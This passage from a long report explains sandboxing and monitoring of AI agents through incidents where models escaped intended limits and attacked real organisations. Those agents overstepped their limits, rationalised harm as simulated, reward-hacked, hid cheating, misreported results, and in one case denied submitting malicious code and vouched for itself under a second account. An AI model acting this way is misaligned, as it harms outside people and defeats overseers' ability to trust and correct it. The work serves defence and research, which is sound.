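The count was also too low. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the review had missed. One of them contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant records, because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search had left out these runs, so nobody had examined them.

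Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and no others as serious. The wider search is more convincing because it applied a fixed rule to every transcript to select the ones Claude would review. But it could only find activity that left a trace in a transcript.

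### An open path, not an escape

These models used connections that someone had left open. None of them escaped from a sandbox by defeating its enforcement. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* now carries a correction on this point. The distinction didn't help the organisations that the models attacked, but it affects the remedy. Moving Irregular's exercises into stronger virtual machines would not have helped if those machines were online too.

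A connection test run only from the agent's container would have caught the problem in the Opus 4.7 case, where the container had a direct internet connection, but probably missed it in the other three. An internal research model got online through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own internet access, and the early Opus 4.6 took the same path. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise.

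People who call a sandbox sealed usually mean that the hypervisor or firewall correctly enforces the policy it receives, that somebody has configured this installation correctly, and that nothing has changed since. Evidence for any one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A flawless hypervisor will still run a virtual machine that somebody connected to the internet by mistake, and Irregular's environments failed because they were misconfigured.

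### Checks before a run

The easiest check is to read the configuration and list every system the agent can contact, every system those can contact in turn, and every credential the agent can reach. For Irregular's exercises, the list would have had to include the target machines. When two companies share the work, they also need to agree which of them is responsible for keeping the environment offline.

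Reading the configuration isn't enough to confirm that a sandbox is sealed, because a setting doesn't always do what it appears to do. In Claude Code, for example, an empty list of permitted domains allowed all traffic, although a reviewer would have expected it to block everything.

The developer can resolve this kind of doubt by testing from inside the sandbox. On the example laptop, a sandboxed command can try to open the cloud key, contact an unapproved website by name and by numeric address, and look up an outside domain name. All of these should fail. The developer should also try something the policy permits. If that fails too, the laptop's connection might just be down. In a larger environment, the same tests have to run from every machine the agent might take over and with every credential it might find. The tests take little time, but they cover only the destinations someone thought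 to try. They would have revealed Claude Code's empty list at once, but probably not its mishandling of malformed names.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) sets out what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, each evaluation must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. The keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. The tester should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

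#### Having a model look for weaknesses

Anthropic also wants testers to have the model itself look for a way out before the evaluation starts. The model first analyses the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench similarly runs each container inside a virtual machine.

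This can uncover routes that no person thought to test. It needs many attempts, though, because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs and a single success is enough to do damage. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, 100 trial attempts would have only about a 10% chance of finding one, and it would take about 3,000 to reach 95%. Anthropic therefore recommends probing at length. Even then, as Anderson pointed out in 1972, failed break-ins don't prove that a system is secure.

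Anthropic's search of its own recent evaluations suggests that checks should concentrate on how the sandbox is configured. In the runs that used its sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

#### Tasks that can't be finished

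Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since agents that can't reach their target tend to look elsewhere. A check at the start may not be enough, because the target can become unreachable later. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The early Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. It then tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working, and seven later attempts also failed.

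Testing that command beforehand would have exposed the fault and might have prevented harm. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where the target disappeared and offered it a way to stop without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time.

#### Instructions instead of claims

Every prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope, and Anthropic asks testers to phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if the sandbox fails, when the second sentence would be false. A model told that it has no access may then mistake the real internet for part of the simulation, which is how these models explained much of what they did.

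Still, an instruction is a weak limit. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to contact only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The runs in the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start would have been much further back.

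### Checking again after changes

A sandbox that passed every test may later no longer be sealed, because someone has updated its software, added a tool or connected a shared service. Often no single change looks dangerous. A developer might allow access to a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library, then give the sandbox a token for a private project, and finally mount a folder of realistic test data. After the third change, code in the sandbox can read the data and upload it.

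*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looked for safeguards against this kind of drift in AI companies' published safety frameworks and the laws that apply to those companies. The documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes in some detail, but not who writes the policies that these controls enforce. They describe reviewing new code one change at a time, which would not show the combined effect of the changes. The paper also found that someone is named to authorise widening a model's deployment before an audit, but no one is named to authorise narrowing it. The analysis covered a generic company and used public sources, and real companies may well have people in these roles without saying so.

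The tests should run automatically before each use, as Anthropic now asks, instead of relying on someone to decide which changes are important. The four break-ins go back to January, and neither company learned of the misconfiguration until July. A connection test before each evaluation could have found it months earlier if it had covered the targets as well as the container.

### What a proof covers

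Formal verification provides the strongest available evidence that a mechanism is correct. Engineers write an exact description of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code matches it in every case, not just the particular cases that tests check. A computer checks each step of the proof.

#### The seL4 kernel

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The seL4 project has proved that, in the configurations it has verified, the kernel's code behaves exactly as its specification says. For some configurations, it has also proved that a program can't change data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability), or learn information from other programs without authorisation (confidentiality). The verified code is about 10,000 lines long, so it comes much closer than Linux to the small, fully analysed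 monitor that Anderson wanted.

The proof depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- The hardware works as the model of it predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines that run when the computer starts, are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or don't misbehave.
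- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The project acknowledges that this is false, because the proof doesn't cover timing channels.

The project's record suggests that these are the right things to worry about. Since 2009, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code. But people have found defects in configurations without a proof, such as those for several processor cores, and small defects in every kind of unverified code the kernel relies on, including the start-up code.

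The theorems also guarantee isolation only if the operator sets up the system properly. Integrity, for example, holds between two programs only if neither has permission to write to the other's memory. An operator who grants that permission removes the isolation, even though the theorem is still true. For some configurations, developers can describe the permissions they want in a formal language, and a verified program sets up the system to match. The proof then covers the setup as well as the isolation mechanism, as long as the developers described the permissions correctly.

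A product described as "built on a verified kernel" doesn't always use the verified configuration. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) presents an access-control system that runs on seL4. According to the paper's list of assumptions, the deployed version includes start-up code, device drivers and platform code that the proof doesn't cover.

#### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has verified part of a hypervisor that its customers already use. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes this part, a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices on servers with AWS's Graviton5 chips. The rest of the hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create and what resources they get, but it must go through this component for any operation that touches a customer's data.

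The confidentiality proof is a form of noninterference, stated one step at a time. Write *s* ~ *t* if an observer can't distinguish two states of the system. Suppose the same operation takes *s*₁ to *s*₁′ and *s*₂ to *s*₂′. The property is then

if *s*₁ ~ *s*₂, then *s*₁′ ~ *s*₂′.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the example of a program that sets a public value to 1 only if a private value meets some condition. Two machines that looked the same from outside may look different after running the program, which reveals something about their private values. If no single operation can create such a difference, no sequence of operations can either.

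A proof can establish this where a monitor can't, since engineers complete it in advance and it covers every pair of states.

The integrity property is simpler and requires that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other unchanged. The confidentiality property also allows for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release. In a 2026 conference talk, Becker, Chong and colleagues said the models and proofs run to about 330,000 lines. These cover the main operations for managing virtual machines, power management and part of the handling of memory and instruction faults. They do not yet cover attached PCI devices or the simulated interrupt controller. Mulligan (2025) says in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the results on correct behaviour hold only if the modelling assumptions are accurate. Saidi's examples of these assumptions are that the hardware is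 correct and that the Rust compiler, which turns the source code into a working program, is correct.

This is very good evidence about the boundary between virtual machines. It doesn't cover containers that share a kernel inside one virtual machine, or whether the virtual machine has an internet connection. Irregular's exercises and the Mac files that Cowork's designers had attached to its virtual machine would have been just as exposed on a verified hypervisor.

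### Monitoring while the agent runs

A proof or test completed before a run will not reveal a connection that somebody opens partway through. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A reviewer who read a random 1% of transcripts would have had about a 7% chance of seeing any of the seven runs.

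Network logs are a better way to check that a sandbox is sealed. If the sandbox is supposed to be offline, any connection to a public address is a breach, and a simple rule can detect it regardless of what the model intended. The log should come from equipment outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it, and should cover the targets too. It also records traffic from background programs, which may never appear in the transcript. The log is less useful once the policy allows some destinations, because it shows the destination, time and amount of data, but not whose account received it. An upload to an attacker's account on a permitted service can look the same as an upload to the user's.

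Logs from the host and the guest record other events, such as programs starting, accounts gaining administrator rights and files changing. In OpenAI's July failure, responders finally stopped the runs because of unusual use of a server's accounts.

#### Isolation also hides activity

Stronger isolation makes less of the activity inside a sandbox visible from the host. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why the monitoring software on employees' computers couldn't inspect what Claude was doing. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single hypervisor process.

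The host can monitor what crosses the boundary, including network traffic and changes to shared folders. To observe activity inside the guest, an operator needs a logging program there, and an agent with root access to the guest can switch it off or falsify its records. Airlock avoids this by keeping its log outside the agent's virtual machine.

#### Monitors that read the model's work

Another model can read the agent's transcript or its proposed actions and flag actions that look dangerous. Anthropic tested several such monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. None of these monitors had been running when the incidents happened.

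| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 66% | Blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model itself had noted the harm |
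| Cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% | Flagged over 40% |

The offline monitor did so badly on Mythos 5 because it also read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half the actions. Reasoning can still help a monitor, since the research model's reasoning revealed that incident. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases, and nothing the model wrote would have affected a network rule.

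The cyber classifiers' results are less useful than they look, because they flagged the exercises' instructions before the models had done anything. They would have blocked the legitimate test along with the break-in, which is why testers switch them off. Anthropic has since built a monitor specifically to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and reports that it reliably catches these incidents. But Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it built the monitor, so catching them is a minimum requirement more than a prediction of how well it will catch new ones.

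#### When a monitor flags something

Anthropic's new monitor blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asks outside testers to use a similar monitor that knows the exercise's scope, follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes outside that scope. Using such a monitor in training adds the risk that a model learns to avoid detection, so Anthropic modified its training version to avoid rewarding that.

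Ending the run automatically matters because people are slow and sometimes decide wrongly, as OpenAI's staff did in June when they let a flagged test continue. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. Mythos 5's malicious software package was public for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. The automatic stop also needs testing, since OpenAI's failed when it was needed in September.

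## Unintended behaviour: attempts to cross the boundary and harm inside it

Even a sealed and closely monitored sandbox prevents only some unintended behaviour, because an agent can do harm without getting out. Sometimes a model breaks the enforcement, which is a sandbox escape in the strict sense. In other cases it uses an opening somebody left by mistake, or does damage with access it was deliberately given under the policy.

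| What the model does | Example | What a sandbox can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks the enforcement | OpenAI's agents got online in July 2026 through unknown flaws in a package server | Stop the model, unless the enforcing software has a flaw it can find |
| Uses an opening | Anthropic's models attacked real companies from tests that should have been offline | Nothing, until someone finds the opening and closes it |
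| Misuses permitted access | A coding agent deletes work in the project folder | Limit the damage, if the policy gives the agent less access |

One incident can involve all of these. OpenAI's agents first left notes using a credential that happened to give them write access, and only later exploited flaws. Anthropic reports a simpler case of breaking the enforcement, in which an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

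### How often models go beyond their limits

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models' willingness to leave a sandbox. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most scenarios had no solution inside it, so a model that respected the boundary would fail the task. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5. Two earlier models, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, did so in 21% and 39% of scenarios, respectively.

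These figures measure willingness more than skill, so they don't predict how often a model could break a strong sandbox. Ordinary tasks also rarely combine an easy way out of the sandbox with a strong reason to take it. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of models in use found misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single outputs) it checked, or fewer than 100 per million, and that the aim was always to finish the user's task. That rate isn't comparable with the others, because one task can take hundreds of completions.

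The low rate for Mythos 5.2 is hard to interpret because it and Fable 5.2, a version with stricter safeguards, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. As an extreme example, suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios and never crossed the boundary in those. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean it crossed the boundary in 31% of the rest.

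Nobody has published the figures that would settle this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines separate automated audits in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

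Some outside evidence suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it measured cheating, not escapes.

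Awareness probably doesn't account for all of Anthropic's improvement. In the audits, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had nearly the same awareness scores, 36% and 35%, yet Mythos 5.1 left the weakened sandbox more than six times as often. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also do things it would not do to real people, which would raise the measured rate. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its own incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated.

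A model's harness (the software around it) and instructions can also affect how often it compromises systems outside its task. After the July failure, OpenAI built a test to measure this while a model works on ExploitGym. The baseline used the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models. With Codex's harness and its instructions to stay within bounds, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline, so a rate of 20% would become less than 0.2%. OpenAI calls the result preliminary. It changed the harness and the instructions together, so the test doesn't show which of them made the difference.

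Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. It would still leave up to seven of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and one agent was enough to find and share the exposed credentials.

### The UK institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents a real internet connection. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from simulated company networks. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do under the same conditions. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity.

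In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against reading these counts as rates, because most of the actions came from one agent and AISI didn't establish that the two models ran under matching conditions. Counting runs instead of actions corrects for the one very active agent, but not for any difference in conditions. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%).

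The most serious case lasted 34 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found an unrelated open-source project whose name matched a keyword. It wrongly inferred that a machine in the exercise would install this software through an automatic update, so it submitted malicious code to the project. When someone objected, it denied the accusation and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The code would have compromised the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded the installer if the maintainer had accepted it.

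People prevented this. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment and warned others publicly, and the maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's sandbox worked throughout. Its virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. The policy allowed traffic to the whole internet, so it also permitted creating accounts and submitting code. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because the agent was using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

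A narrower policy would have prevented the attack without any change to the model. If the agents had only been able to download tools from chosen sources, they could not have registered accounts, submitted code or sent files to the maintainers. They also could not have left public messages for other agents, which some later runs found and used. Allowing access to all of GitHub would still have let them submit code. To prevent that, AISI could have used a proxy that refused everything except downloads, or copied the tools into the sandbox beforehand.

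Either change would have made the test less realistic, so AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models. It admits it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these exercises, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time.

### Why the models carried on

AISI's instructions contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within its scope, and AISI had not told agents to leave real people alone. But agents also went outside that scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

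Mythos 5 was also unusually willing to attack. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that in AISI's own replays, the attack rate did not fall when researchers edited the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When AISI asked, the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful, and then carried it out. It wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated ones were real.

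Anthropic had found a similar pattern in the incidents from its own tests. In July it said the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. By September Anthropic no longer trusted that explanation, because it relied on the models' own statements about what they believed. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

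The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public registry. Anthropic showed each tool result from that run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised only about 1% as real. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It answered yes up to 88% of the time soon after settling on its plan, but close to 0% of the time by the point when it published the package.

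Changing the model's stated beliefs had little effect on its actions. Just before the model committed to the plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. Only an explicit statement that a server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays. AISI's equally explicit statement about a real person had no such effect. The two experiments used different situations, so it isn't clear why the results differ, but a developer can't count on such a statement to stop a model.

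The other models reasoned differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, partly because it could reach it from the exercise's network. The missing network limit therefore made the attack possible and was also taken by the model as a sign of permission. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

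Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that a model had goals beyond its task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It relied heavily on other models to classify the transcripts, and its researchers could not check every result by hand.

### How training can produce this behaviour

Much of an agent's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores the results. Training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a model that reaches it in an unintended way earns the same reward as one that does the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking.

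OpenAI found examples of unintended behaviour in the training of the model behind most of the July attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a weakness in the testing tool, copied the original and earned a high reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to gain control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

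Rewards like these may explain why such probing increased over one of the model's training runs. Reinforcement learning should produce this kind of increase when some tasks have no legitimate solution, and OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to find all of those tasks.

The agents' reasoning in July also suggests that they were trying to score well. According to OpenAI, most had already cheated to get the secret text that ExploitGym asks for. They had read online that the grader also checked whether they had exploited the intended flaw, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way past that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the check, so the extra attacks could not have improved their scores.

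#### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic tested this explanation. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) further trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments, all of which allowed some form of cheating, and called the result Hacker-Opus. They then tested it in simulations based on the summer's incidents. Another language model wrote the results of every tool call, so no real system was at risk.

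In one simulation based on the AISI test, Hacker-Opus was told that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the exercise was in scope. It attacked an outside organisation's systems even after describing them as real. In a version of the OpenAI incident, it attacked the package server, stole credentials for the cluster, looked for the answers on Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. In another simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked the site, found that it appeared to be real, and attacked it.

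Before the extra training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack. Since it differed from Hacker-Opus only in that training, the training very probably caused the change. Anthropic also ran the simulations on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly as Hacker-Opus.

It's less certain that reward hacking caused the real incidents. Every environment in the experiment was exploitable. When Anthropic stopped to review its normal environments in April 2026, it flagged just over 10% of them, and some of those had other faults. Anthropic regards cheating in training as one cause among several. It also could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common during reinforcement learning.

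Hacker-Opus would have been hard to identify with ordinary tests. It appeared aligned, meaning it behaved as its developers intended, where there was no clear grader or where misconduct would not have earned a reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or gain rewards beyond the current task.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learn to cheat in training start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at AISI, outside any company's production training, and found some of the same effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

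Alignment training can also fail because it leaves out tool use. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* explains that most of the alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of chat conversations in which the model used no tools. This had been enough for a chatbot, but the good behaviour didn't carry over well to agents. When Anthropic repeated this kind of training on a smaller model, misconduct in agent tests fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

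### Harm that needs no escape

On the example laptop, the agent can do damage without breaking a rule, because the policy lets it change anything in the billing program's folder.

The agent might delete some of the developer's unfinished work because it decides that work is causing the test to fail. The operating system can't distinguish a useful deletion from a disastrous one. Taking away the ability to delete doesn't solve the problem. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a test in which a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite some code but forgot to provide the tool for deleting files. The model emptied the files instead. A copy that the agent can't change is better protection. The project's Git history may not qualify, because it is usually stored in the same folder as the code.

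Flawed code is harder to notice. The agent could make the failing test pass by having the billing program skip any customer record that would crash it, and those customers would never receive a bill. A model that has learned to satisfy graders might well choose this repair, because the test acts as its grader. The agent could also introduce a flaw deliberately. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code or falsified labels used to monitor AI.

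File and network limits can't detect that a repair is wrong, and the damage starts only when the company runs the program outside the sandbox. The developer can reduce the risk by reading the changes and by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, so that it can't tailor its repair to those tests. Such tests will still catch only the faults that their author thought of.

The agent can also mislead the developer about what it did. In another of Transformer's examples, Mythos Preview came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it wasn't supposed to read. It didn't admit this, and gave an estimate with a range it described as "tight but not implausibly tight". These cases seem to have involved only early versions of that model. But peralice looked at runs in which Fable 5.2 seemed to have behaved honestly, and found that some of its descriptions gave slightly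 different numbers from its code, which changed what the solution did.

A sandbox with a stricter file limit would have kept Mythos Preview out of the database, and a log stored outside the sandbox would have recorded that it read the data. OpenAI found that some of its agents tried to erase or alter their outputs to hide cheating from the grader, but none of the attempts it observed changed the records that graders and monitors ultimately used. But a log can't confirm that an agent's summary is accurate, so the developer still has to compare the summary with the code and rerun the tests.

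### Whether containment is enough

Containment could be enough for an agent with narrow access. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. A download-only policy would have stopped the attack in AISI's test. Even a model like Hacker-Opus can damage little in an offline sandbox that holds nothing valuable and is deleted after each test, so the developer doesn't need to know why it misbehaves.

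But the access has to stay narrow, and there are strong reasons to widen it. AISI opened its test to the internet to make it realistic, and a coding agent needs to edit real files to be useful. People may also widen a model's access because they trust it. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model released so far, mainly because it was more capable. Narrow limits also don't stop an agent from doing its work badly.

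Anthropic therefore treats containment as a supplement to alignment, and points out that containment doesn't address why a model takes dangerous actions. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. If 1 in 1,000 sandboxes had an accidental opening, and models used such openings as often as they left Anthropic's weakened sandbox, then in 100,000 runs Mythos 5 would use about 39 openings and Mythos 5.2 about three. Making openings ten times rarer would reduce Mythos 5's total to about four, nearly the same improvement as switching to the newer model. Doing both would reduce the expected number to well below one.

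For most working agents, containment is more accurately seen as a supplement to alignment, because people rely on the code and answers that leave the sandbox. But alignment is less certain than containment. A developer can test in a few minutes whether a sandboxed command can open the cloud key, whereas Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave, and newer models are more likely to suspect they are being tested. AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries.
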